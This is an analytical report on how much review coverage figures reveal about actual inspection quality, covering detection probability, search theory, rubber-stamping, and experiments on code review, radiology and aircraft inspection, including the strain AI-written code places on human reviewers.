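# Nominal and effective review coverage: inspection depth, review speed and rubber-stamping

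## What a review coverage figure counts and what it leaves out

Organisations that check work before releasing it often report how much of it they have checked. A software company counts the code changes that a second engineer approved, and a hospital pharmacy counts the prescriptions that a pharmacist verified. The resulting percentage, called a review coverage figure, depends only on whether each item has a record of a review.

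Two software teams can both truthfully report that they review 100% of their changes, even if a reviewer spends twenty minutes reading each change on one team and only one minute on the other. Hardly anyone would expect the faster team to catch as many bugs.

What the teams report is *nominal coverage*, the share of items that somebody has, on record, reviewed. What differs between them is *detection probability*, the chance that a given review finds a flaw of a given kind, if the flaw is there. Averaging that chance over all items, with unreviewed items counted as zero, gives *effective coverage*:

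effective coverage = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ

Here N is the number of items and pᵢ is the detection probability for item i. Suppose a reviewer who spends twenty minutes on a change has a 60% chance of noticing a certain kind of bug, and one who spends one minute has a 10% chance. Effective coverage is then 60% for the slower team and 10% for the faster one. If the slower team stopped reviewing half its changes, its nominal coverage would drop to 50% and its effective coverage to 30%, which is still three times that of the faster team, which reviews everything. Effective coverage is nominal coverage multiplied by the average detection probability of the reviews that took place, so the two are equal only if no review misses anything.

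A team has a separate effective coverage for each kind of flaw, because a quick reader may catch nearly every misleading variable name and almost no errors in how two processes share memory. The average also gives every item equal weight, however many flaws it contains. If a team merges ninety small changes with a detection probability of 0.8 each and ten large ones at 0.2, its effective coverage is 74%. But if the ten large changes contain half of all the flaws, reviewers will catch only half of the flaws. Since pᵢ can't be observed directly, estimating it takes extra work, such as planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find.

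Software with high nominal coverage can still have many defects. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, examined large open-source projects, including Qt, a framework for building applications. In Qt 5.0.0, 254 components had defects that needed fixing within six months of release, and reviewers had covered every recorded change in 222 of them. But about 90% of all Qt components had full coverage, so it is fairer to compare defect rates. The same counts imply that 18% of the fully covered components had such defects, against 23% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the next release, Qt 5.1.0, the difference was wide (11% against 35%) and statistically significant. Coverage is therefore somewhat informative about defects, but how informative varied even between two consecutive releases of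 one product.

Much of the newer evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review before being merged into a shared code base. Meta calls them diffs. AI coding agents now write a large share of them, and volume has grown faster than the supply of reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% and the number of diffs per developer by 51%, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. If those two increases multiply, each developer now submits about three times as many lines, and colleagues with the same hours for reviewing have a third of the time per line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company that May, and that the typical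 engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes. A company in that position can add reviewers, hand some reviews to software, or, without changing its nominal coverage, let reviewers read less of each change.

Even nominal coverage depends on what counts as reviewed. McIntosh and colleagues counted a change as covered if they could link it to an entry in the project's review tool, including changes that only the original author had approved, though they remark that these "have essentially not been reviewed". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, required a formal review by a human other than the author. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked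 for any recorded review activity and then checked who had produced it. In their sample of AI-written pull requests, 38.6% had some review and 15.9% had some human participation.

### Signs of depth

*Review depth* is how thoroughly a reviewer examined an item, as shown by time spent, parts opened, tests run or questions answered. Researchers and managers seldom have all of these, so they use whatever the review software logs, and the same five quantities recur.

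| Indicator | What it measures directly | What can move it while depth stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Material per unit of time, such as lines of code per hour | Repetitive or simple material, which reads faster |
| Time per item | Minutes that a reviewer spends on one item | The size of the item; interruptions with the page still open |
| Batch size | Amount of material that reaches the reviewer at once | How authors split up their work |
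| Comments made | Number or length of written remarks | The quality of the work; a reviewer's taste for writing |
| Parts opened | Files, pages or images that the reviewer displayed | Scrolling past; software that displays everything on one page |

Review rate is change size divided by review time, so quoting one of the three without the others can mislead. Spending twenty minutes on a 200-line change is 600 lines per hour, while spending one minute on a five-line change is 300. If the two teams in the example wrote changes of those sizes, the one-minute team would be reading more slowly. Unlike the other four, batch size describes the task before review begins, so it can only give a reason to expect shallow reading.

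A second difficulty with time is that most records leave out *active review time*, the time a reviewer spends examining the item. Review software records when an author uploads a change and when somebody approves it, but most of that interval is waiting, and active review time is a small and unknown part of it. McIntosh and colleagues had only these two timestamps, and they labelled a change "hastily reviewed" if it went from upload to approval faster than 200 lines per hour, a limit they took from earlier advice on good practice. At that rate a 100-line change needs thirty minutes, so it counts as hasty if it is approved within twenty. If the same change waits in a queue for three days and then gets a ten-second glance, it doesn't count. The reviews this measure flags were almost certainly rushed, but it misses an unknown number of others, as the researchers acknowledge.

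Meta (2022) described an effort to shorten "Time In Review", the time a diff spends waiting for a reviewer to act. Its engineers worried that this would encourage people to approve diffs without reading them, so they also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff, which should fall if rubber-stamping rose. Eyeball Time comes much closer than a coverage figure to measuring how thoroughly reviewers inspect code, but it still measures only looking, and it could also fall because diffs got smaller or were displayed better.

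Comments are the easiest trace of review to collect, but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Bodkin and colleagues found that humans kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use in open-source AI projects, while their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 level. We would expect this pattern if nominal coverage held and depth declined, but the ratio also falls when changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments on each. The comments also contain little text to analyse. In the data behind *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of reviewers' habits with AI-written code, the median human comment on a line of code had 11 words, and 24% had five or fewer. Duma and colleagues point out that the absence of comments does not prove that nobody reviewed a change, because a maintainer may read it closely and approve it without commenting.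 Counting comments can also overstate review, because their category of human review comments includes "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which somebody can type without opening a file.

Some of the deepest checking leaves no trace in the review record. In *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, 62.5% of respondents described checking such code more deeply because it can look clean and still be wrong, for instance by running it on their own machines. If a reviewer spends an hour doing this and finds nothing, the log may show only one click. Respondents have reason to overstate their own diligence, but the survey shows why a sparse record is weak evidence that a review was shallow.

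The indicators are more useful when they are low. A reviewer who never opened a file and ran no tests that touch it has almost no chance of finding a flaw in it, and one who spent four seconds of active time on 500 lines can't have read them. Such records can put an upper bound on the probability of detecting a flaw in a particular item, but not a lower bound, because a reviewer can display every file for an hour and take in nothing.

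### Approval rates and rubber-stamping

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careless or the submitted work is good. Suppose a share q of submitted items have a flaw serious enough to block them, reviewers detect such flaws with probability p, and they never reject a sound item. The approval rate is then 1 − qp. If 5% of a team's submissions have such flaws and its reviewers find them all, the team approves 95% of submissions. A team with flaws in half its submissions and reviewers who find one in ten also approves 95%, but 45 of every 100 submissions are approved with a serious flaw.

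A change in the approval rate over time is also ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests and found that their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. The paper offers three possible explanations: the reviewers had learned that the code deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they had slipped into approving by habit. It leans towards habit because comments per review fell as approvals rose. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the paper acknowledges that it had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

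*Rubber-stamping* means approving an item without examining it enough to form one's own judgement. It depends on the examination rather than the item's quality, so even a flawless item can be rubber-stamped, and a reviewer who misses a bug after a careful review has not rubber-stamped it. How much examination is enough depends on the item, and ten seconds will do for a corrected spelling mistake. Yu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for reviewers who reduce their effort after approving a long run of work with few defects. Their definition includes a single cause, but at least four should be distinguished because they call for different remedies and leave different traces.

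The simplest cause of shallow review is too little time. A reviewer with forty changes and two hours has three minutes for each, however conscientious they are. If time is the cause, reviews should be shallower on busy days and deeper on quiet ones, and smaller or fewer submissions should help. Reviewers seem to know this, since 45% of the respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost* said they manage the load by such means as asking for smaller changes, queueing requests or rejecting them.

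Trust based on an author's past work is harder to judge, because acting on it can be sensible. If one author's work rarely contains flaws, a minute spent reviewing it will on average catch fewer of them than a minute spent on someone else's, so a reviewer with limited time does well to give it less attention. But the reviewer then becomes less likely to catch any flaw the trusted work does contain. Much of the evidence for trust also comes from the reviews themselves, and a reviewer who notices one flaw in ten will see a clean record where a better reviewer would see a bad one. Practitioners say they are wary of such trust with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when doubts remained, though they said they would make much the same range of checks as for human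 work. These are self-reports, and they fit poorly with the rising approvals that Yu and colleagues found in the logs.

A reviewer who does not understand the code can give an empty approval even when every indicator of depth is present. They may spend twenty minutes on the code, open all the files, and still have no view of their own about whether it works. More time would do little to help such a reviewer, but assigning a different one might help. In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, the journal version of the Qt study, McIntosh added reviewers' expertise in the relevant area to the analysis and found that it too had a significant link with defects after release.

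Pressure to approve comes from deadlines, from senior colleagues, or from targets for speed like the one Meta was worried about. A reviewer who knows that the answer has to be yes may not bother to read, which lowers detection probability and therefore effective coverage. Or the reviewer may read properly, find the flaw, and approve anyway. Effective coverage counts this second case as a success because it measures only whether reviews find flaws, not whether anybody acts on them.

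### Two open questions

Whether a better figure than nominal coverage is practical depends partly on how detection falls as review time shrinks. If reviewers work well up to some speed and then fail abruptly, an organisation could keep its current percentage and stop counting reviews faster than that speed. Advice such as a limit of 200 lines per hour makes sense only if something like this is true. If detection instead declines a little with every minute removed, any cut-off is arbitrary and each review needs its own weight. McIntosh and colleagues report that lowering their threshold from 200 lines per hour to 100 made little difference to their results. This hints that 200 is not a special limit, but the test was weak because they used elapsed time as a proxy for reading time.

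Organisations may also struggle to record depth in a way that reviewers cannot easily fake. Meta used Eyeball Time as a check on another target. If managers had rewarded it directly, reviewers could have raised it by leaving a page open, just as they could meet a quota of comments with a stock phrase. Bodkin and colleagues list several such measures for AI laboratories, but they warn that stable values are not evidence of good comprehension and would use the measures only to decide where to look harder. They propose having independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work about what it does and how it fails, at short notice and without letting them use AI. Cramming for these questions is harder than leaving a page open, but the questioning takes far more of everyone's time, and no laboratory has tried it yet.

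## Theory: how the chance of finding a flaw depends on time

In the standard mathematical theory of search, the chance of finding something rises smoothly with time, with no threshold to justify a fixed speed limit. Bernard Koopman developed the theory for the US Navy during the Second World War to calculate how likely a ship or aircraft was to find something at sea. His paper *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) later set out methods for applying probability to detection.

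### From searching the sea to inspecting products

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, derives Koopman's formula from three assumptions. A lifeboat lies still and is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A. An aircraft flies over the area on a path whose stretches are placed at random relative to one another. Its crew always sees the boat within a strip of width W along the path and never sees it outside that strip.

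Divide the path, of length L, into n short stretches. Each sweeps an area of WL/n, so it has a chance of WL/(nA) of passing over the boat. Because the stretches are independent, the chances of missing multiply, and the chance that the whole flight misses the boat is

(1 − WL/(nA))^n, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows.

An aircraft flying at speed V covers L = Vt in time t. The chance that its crew has found the boat by then is therefore

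1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ = A/(WV).

Here τ is the time the aircraft needs to sweep an area as large as A. It is also the average time to find the boat if the crew keeps looking until they find it. After τ minutes the crew has only a 63% chance of having found the boat, because a random path crosses some places more than once and misses others.

In an inspection task, the item corresponds to the sea, and the strip is the part the inspector sees as their eyes move across the item. An inconspicuous flaw has a larger τ than an obvious one. Doubling the length of the item also doubles τ, so the inspector needs twice as long for the same chance of finding the flaw. This is a reason to measure review rate rather than minutes per item, at least for flaws that a reviewer can find just by looking.

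But people also look straight at flaws and fail to recognise them. Colin Drury, an industrial engineer at the State University of New York at Buffalo, added this possibility in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975), a study of how inspectors check flat glass. In one experiment inspectors searched sheets of glass for known defects. In another they judged whether a small dot, already in front of their eyes, was above or below the required standard. Drury used the two sets of results to predict how inspectors would perform in the factory. With random search, the combined model is

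p(t) = a(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where p(t) is the detection probability after t minutes and a is the chance that the inspector recognises a flaw once they look at it.

Ghylin, Schwaninger and colleagues (2008), in *Screening Enhancements*, fitted a version of this curve to the response times of students who looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of bags. The students had ten seconds per image, and the curve included a fixed delay for deciding and responding. For threats that the students found, the curve accounted for 98% of the variation on average. This supports the curve less than the figure suggests, because the researchers could fit it only where a student had found at least four of the six threats of one type shown under one image setting, and almost any smoothly rising curve will pass close to so few points.

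### Search failures and decision failures

The formula separates two ways of missing a flaw. In a search failure, the reviewer never looks at the flaw. In a decision failure, they look at it but judge it harmless or don't register it as a flaw. Time appears only in the search part of the formula, so as t grows, p(t) approaches a and goes no higher. If a is 0.8, the reviewer will miss one flaw in five on average, even with unlimited time.

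The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives some idea of how often professionals fail in each way. Researchers filmed twelve experienced airline inspectors looking for cracks around the rivets of metal panels, and eleven of the recordings were usable. The researchers counted a search as successful if the inspector paused at a cracked rivet and moved their head or flashlight for a better view, and they counted the inspector's conclusion about that rivet as the decision. Search success ranged from 44% to 69%, and the share of correct decisions after a successful search ranged from 44% to 100%. Ten of the eleven inspectors did worse at search than at decision, so most of them could probably have found more cracks by looking for longer. However, the method may overstate search failures, because an inspector who saw a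 crack and dismissed it without pausing would look the same on film as one who never saw it.

The exception paused at about half of the cracked rivets and then passed more than half of those as sound. Yet when he examined a real Boeing 737, he found 12 of its 13 most obvious flaws. The report suggests that the cracks in the panels did not look the way he expected. Studying a sample crack for five minutes might have helped him, while another hour with the panels would have made little difference.

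Like this inspector, a code reviewer who does not understand the code has a low a. An organisation can raise a by training reviewers, choosing better-qualified ones or giving them better instruments. When other inspectors checked the same type of panels with eddy currents, which reveal cracks electrically, they typically detected 90% of cracks about 0.10 inches long. Of the twelve inspectors working by eye, eleven needed cracks 0.16 to 0.36 inches long to reach 90%, and the twelfth needed cracks 0.91 inches long. A code reviewer may gain a similar advantage by running a program's tests as well as reading the code.

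### One reviewer and 480 minutes

The following example uses hypothetical numbers. A reviewer has 480 minutes a day and divides them equally among the items that arrive. One item in ten contains a single flaw, τ is 10 minutes and a is 0.8. The reviewer looks at every item, so nominal coverage is 100% in each row.

| Items per day | Minutes per item | Detection probability | Flaws present | Flaws found | Flaws missed |
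|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 69% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 96 | 5 | 31% | 9.6 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 480 | 1 | 8% | 48 | 3.7 | 44 |

The reviewer finds more than twice as many flaws at 480 items a day as at 24, but misses about sixty times as many. A manager who counted only the flaws caught would therefore think that review had improved as the workload grew. The number found can't grow much further, because under these assumptions it approaches a limit of 3.84 a day as more items arrive.

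The slope of this curve is (a/τ)e^(−t/τ), which is steepest at zero and falls smoothly. The first minute spent on an item adds 7.6 percentage points to the chance of finding a flaw, and the twentieth adds 1.1. Cutting a review from two minutes to one therefore lowers that chance much more than cutting it from twenty to nineteen. The curve has no threshold, so there is no particular speed at which review stops working.

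Given this shape, banning quick reviews can reduce the number of flaws found, because the first minute spent on any item is the most productive. Suppose that 480 items containing 48 flaws will go out today whatever happens, and the reviewer has 480 minutes. If they read 24 items for twenty minutes each and ignore the rest, they find 1.7 flaws, and effective coverage is 3.5%. If they spend one minute on every item, they find 3.7, and effective coverage is 7.6%. Spreading the time thinly is therefore the best use of it, but it still misses most of the flaws, even though nominal coverage is 100%.

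Where a reviewer should stop then depends on costs. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives inspection speeds that balance the cost of time against the cost of errors, and a companion paper, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, does the same for inspectors who work through an item in order. In a simple case with random search, suppose that a flaw is present with probability q and that catching it saves v minutes of somebody's work. The reviewer should continue until another minute of reading saves less than a minute of work, which happens at

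t* = τ ln(qav/τ).

With the figures above, a flaw that would take 1,000 minutes to repair later justifies 21 minutes of reading, and one that would take 250 minutes justifies seven. If the repair would take 125 minutes or less, reading isn't worth starting. A recommended speed limit could therefore be sound advice for a particular organisation without reflecting a limit on what people can do, and it would change with how long missed flaws take to repair.

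### The speed–accuracy trade-off

People make more errors when they do the same task faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), Drury reported seven studies of inspection in which speed had similar effects whatever the product. He wrote that theoretical models could only partly explain these effects.

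The trade-off describes what happens when one person speeds up. In the aircraft study, slower inspectors were often no more accurate than faster ones. One inspector found 73 of the 117 cracks in the panels in 40 minutes, while another found 57 in 95 minutes. Across the group, time spent on the panels predicted performance poorly, although inspectors who took longer over all their tasks combined tended to do better. People differ in both τ and a, and those differences can easily hide the effect of time. A record that one reviewer spent twice as long as another is therefore weak evidence about which of them found more.

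The faster of those two inspectors also marked 40 sound rivets as cracked, while the slower one marked four. Some of the difference in cracks found may therefore have come from the faster inspector's greater willingness to report anything suspicious. The formula for p(t) leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every change would have a detection probability of 100%, even though those objections would not help anyone tell flawed changes from sound ones.

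Managers have some reason to doubt that faster work must be less accurate, because changes that improve quality in factories often raise output too. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* (1994) attributes the apparent conflict with the trade-off to different kinds of intervention. If a manager only tells people to hurry, they move down the existing curve and miss more. Better lighting, clearer instructions or a better display can reduce τ, so that people find as much in less time. When a company reports faster reviews, the review times alone don't show which of these happened.

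### What could produce a threshold

Random search assumes that the reviewer can start finding flaws in the first second, but a code reviewer may well need a minute or more to learn what the change is for. This orientation time could be added to the formula in the same way as the fixed delay in the model used by Ghylin and colleagues, which stands for deciding and responding. With either delay, p(t) is zero until the delay has passed and follows the usual curve afterwards.

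Working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, might matter even more. Some flaws are visible only to someone who connects two places, such as a function that sometimes returns nothing and a distant piece of code that assumes it always returns something. If the reviewer comes upon each place with the usual chance and always remembers the first on reaching the second, the detection probability is a(1 − e^(−t/τ))². This curve starts almost flat, steepens and then flattens again. In long changes, reviewers probably sometimes forget the first place before they reach the second, which would make the real curve lower still.

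The next table applies these variations to the same reviewer, with the number of flaws found per day in brackets. It also includes a perfectly systematic search, in which the reviewer goes through the item in order and never looks at the same place twice.

| Kind of search | 24 items, 20 minutes each | 96 items, 5 minutes each | 480 items, 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 69% (1.7) | 31% (3.0) | 8% (3.7) |
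| Perfectly systematic search | 80% (1.9) | 40% (3.8) | 8% (3.8) |
| Random search after a one-minute delay | 68% (1.6) | 26% (2.5) | 0% (0) |
| Random search for a flaw in two places | 60% (1.4) | 12% (1.2) | 0.7% (0.3) |

A one-minute delay hardly affects a twenty-minute review, but it means that a one-minute review finds nothing. Skimming is therefore no longer the best approach, and a reviewer finds the most flaws per day by spending about five minutes on each item, or about thirteen minutes for flaws in two places. With this delay, a team with 480 changes waiting would find more flaws by reading 96 of them for five minutes each (20% nominal coverage) than by skimming all 480 for one minute each (100% nominal coverage).

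Only the delay produces a cut-off, and it lies at very short times. Above it, detection declines gradually as reviews get shorter, and the curve for flaws in two places bends smoothly. These differences would be hard to see in ordinary data, because each curve is close to a straight line over a narrow range of speeds. A linear model could therefore fit records of code inspections well even if the whole curve was far from straight.

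Fatigue could justify a different kind of limit, on the length of a session. People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Similarly, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, well-rested search crews effectively sweep a wider strip than tired ones. A narrower strip means a larger τ. If τ doubled from 10 to 20 minutes halfway through the day in the example, the detection probability of a five-minute review would fall from 31% in the morning to 18% in the afternoon. The review rate would not change, so a limit on lines per hour would not prevent the drop.

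It is unclear how far the vigilance decrement applies to reviewing. The classic experiments used passive monitoring tasks with brief signals, whereas reviewers usually set their own pace and can reread a passage. Part of the decline in those experiments also comes from people becoming less willing to report a doubtful signal, which this report classes as a decision failure. Ghylin and colleagues found no significant change in the students' overall accuracy over the six blocks of the task, though this was a laboratory session rather than a working day.

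### How well the assumptions hold

People rarely read at random. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), a model of systematic search closely matched the point at which 60 students stopped looking. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people did a task that combined search with decision, and they tended to stop after a whole number of passes over the item. Systematic search is also much closer than random search to how people read code or a contract, which is usually from the top. Time pressure may therefore lower the chance of finding a flaw more in some parts of an item than in others, because a reviewer who reads in order and runs out of time halfway has no chance of finding a flaw near the end.

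This affects the average chance of finding a flaw less than one might expect, however. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, which deals with finding targets on a screen, treats search without memory and exhaustive search as the two extremes of the possible results. The U.S. Coast Guard similarly treats random search as a lower bound for an organised search and a perfect sweep as the upper bound. In the table, the results for the two extremes differ most when the reviewer has about τ minutes per item. At one minute they are nearly the same, because a reviewer who sees so little of an item rarely looks at the same place twice.

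Weak attention also brings orderly readers closer to the random curve. The Coast Guard guide compares crews that look for a boat by flying equally spaced parallel tracks, all with the same total search effort. A crew that always sees the boat within its strip finds it 100% of the time. This falls to 75% if the crew has a half chance of seeing the boat over a strip twice as wide, and to 68% if it has a quarter chance over a strip four times as wide. Random search finds the boat 63% of the time. A formula for random search may therefore work well for someone who reads every line in order but pays little attention to each.

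A single value of τ is harder to defend. Experts can recognise some large flaws almost at once, and radiologists do better than chance at spotting abnormal images seen for less than half a second. Other flaws in the same item may take hours to find. Suppose one kind of flaw has a τ of 20 seconds, another has a τ of 100 minutes, and a is 0.8 for both. Lengthening the review from one minute to twenty raises detection of the first kind from 76% to 80%, and of the second from 0.8% to 14.5%. A team that measured its catch rate only with easy planted faults would underestimate how much a longer review helps.

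The formula also treats each flaw as if the others were not there. On the Boeing 737, all twelve inspectors reported a frame that a crack had cut in two, but only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches away. Perhaps the large crack distracted the others. At least one inspector had a practical reason to move on, remarking that the whole frame would need repair anyway. Similarly, a code reviewer who finds one serious bug may stop reading and send the change back. Other bugs may then get through unless somebody reads the whole corrected version.

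For code, the model's least safe assumption is probably that a stays fixed. An inspector can judge a dot on a sheet of glass in a moment, and more time adds little. A reviewer who suspects a line of code can trace where its inputs come from or run it, and may spend most of the review doing so. Extra time then prevents some decision failures as well as search failures, and a hurried reviewer both reaches fewer suspicious lines and dismisses more of those they reach. The results in *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* hint at something similar. Its ten participants handled search and decision separately, as the model assumes, but when they had to do both in one task, they often fell back on simpler rules for deciding.

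## Experiments that fixed or limited the reviewer's time

When reviewers choose their own pace, records of how long they took are weak evidence of how extra time affects a review, partly because the hardest items may take longest. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting how long each person has.

### Halving a radiologist's time

In a pilot study published in 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya, Tejas Shinde and colleagues had five senior radiologists report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at two speeds. The scans came from a pool of 53 that the researchers had sorted into four levels of difficulty. After measuring each radiologist's average reporting time, the researchers randomly assigned each one twelve scans to report at normal speed and another twelve, of similar difficulty, to report twice as fast.

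The five radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of them did worse at the faster speed. If speed made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time (P = .032). Each radiologist worked at their own normal speed and at twice that speed, so the comparison avoids the problem that people differ so much in skill.

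The size of the effect is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points, and it assumes the 120 reports are independent, although they came from five people and at most 53 scans. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object that much of the research on speed uses few radiologists and few scans, which they accept in a pilot but not as grounds for conclusions about radiologists in general. Sokolovskaya herself, in the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to an average workload.

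The figures are also hard to turn into detection probabilities. The 60 cases may include scans with nothing major to miss. Even if every scan had exactly one major finding, any miss rate from 10% to 32% at double speed would be consistent with the random-search formula, depending on how many of the original misses were search failures. The observed 27% fits the formula, but a range that wide makes this a weak test. Because the radiologists were also dictating reports, halving the total time may not have halved the time they spent looking.

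In an older experiment, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (*Lung lesions*, 1988) showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people. The observers saw the images for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. They missed more cancers at one second or less than at four seconds, which was about as good as unlimited time. They noticed nearly all the obvious cancers in a quarter of a second, but missed some of the subtle ones even with no time limit.

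So how detection changes with viewing time depends heavily on the flaw. Requiring everyone to look for at least four seconds would have added little for obvious cancers and left some subtle ones undetected. Decision failures probably explain some of the remaining misses. *Detection or decision errors?* recorded people's eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for early lung cancer and found that they had looked directly at most of the nodules.

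Unlike a chest X-ray, a CT scan consists of many images, and readers can easily leave most of it unsearched. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, described a 2014 experiment in which 13 readers looked for 157 nodules in lung CT scans while a device tracked their gaze. They spent 3 minutes 16 seconds on average and searched 26.7% of the lung tissue, though a hospital's records would list every scan as read. The regions they searched contained between 86 and 143 of the nodules, depending on the reader, and readers recognised between 47% and 83% of the nodules in those regions. Individual readers found between 47 and 114 nodules. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more, though the correlation was only moderate.

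### Uneven attention within one code change

Code reviewers also spread their attention unevenly. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The researchers had planted one fault in the first file and another in the last without telling the participants, and they randomized which fault came first.

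One fault was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation, so customers at membership level 2 did not get their 10% discount. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply a second shipping surcharge to parcels for the UK.

| Planted fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
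| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both faults combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of detecting the discount fault were 64% lower in the last file, which corresponds to a drop of about two-fifths in the probability of detection. The difference for the missing "break" was not statistically significant. They suggest that an experienced programmer recognises a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, while finding the discount fault requires comparing the code with its documentation. This is plausible, but the two effects are too similar, given the number of participants, to establish that position matters more for one fault than for the other.

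The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. The researchers randomised the position of the faults but let participants choose how long to spend, so the experiment does not show that the shorter time caused the missed faults. Participants may also have been tired by the last file, or have been holding too much of the earlier files in mind. Total reviewing time did not predict whether a participant found either fault, much as slower aircraft inspectors were often no more accurate than faster ones. Participants seem to have been unaware of the effect of position, since 73% said after seeing the faults that it had not influenced whether they found the discount fault.

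An earlier experiment by Tobias Baum and colleagues, summarised by Fregnan and colleagues, gives some support to the memory explanation. Reviewers with more working memory were better at finding flaws spread over several places in the code, but working memory was only weakly related to finding other kinds of flaws.

Fregnan and colleagues tested only changes of five files, because they expected file position to matter less in smaller changes and more participants to give up on larger ones. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked at much larger changes in the records of 182 open-source projects. The share of files that later needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth.

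That is a much smaller difference than in the experiment, over many more files. But the measure is blunt, because it flags more than half of the files in every position the paper quotes. Only changes with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also mixes the effect of a file's position with that of the change's size. The paper gives clearer evidence that files in larger changes get less attention. With each extra file in a change, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%, which compounds to a fall of roughly 60% for ten extra files.

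### Rare flaws

Experimenters usually include many flawed items, because otherwise they would need enormous numbers of participants. Two-thirds of the X-rays in the viewing-time experiment showed cancer. In practice, most items that reach a reviewer may be sound, and people search differently when flaws are rare.

In a 2005 study, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of disease. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews studies that found it in professionals too, including radiologists and airport screeners.

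If Wolfe's figures held for 10,000 reviewed items, reviewers would miss 350 of 5,000 flaws at the higher prevalence and 30 of 100 at the lower. Fewer flaws would get through at the lower prevalence, even though effective coverage would drop from 93% to 70%. If an organisation's submissions improve, its reviewers may therefore find a smaller share of the remaining flaws without reading any faster.

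Psychologists explain the change with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets from how readily they report one. If H is the share of targets that a person reports and F is the share of target-free images on which they wrongly report one, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher criterion means that the person demands more evidence before reporting anything. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of the other images. If their criterion rises until they miss 30%, with sensitivity unchanged, their false alarms fall to under 1%. They can see as well as before but have become more reluctant to object.

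Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to come from decision failures. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. A stricter criterion leads people to reject targets they have looked at, so more looking time may not help.

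Rarity may cause search failures as well. In the dual-threshold model, one leading account, people who rarely find anything also give up on each image sooner. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving displays to activation thresholds rather than early stopping.

Making people slow down should help if early stopping is the main cause. Wolfe's group tried that and several other remedies, such as having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, and that this also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite a different experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. Their own analysis found no significant difference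 between studies with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds, but those studies also differed in many other ways.

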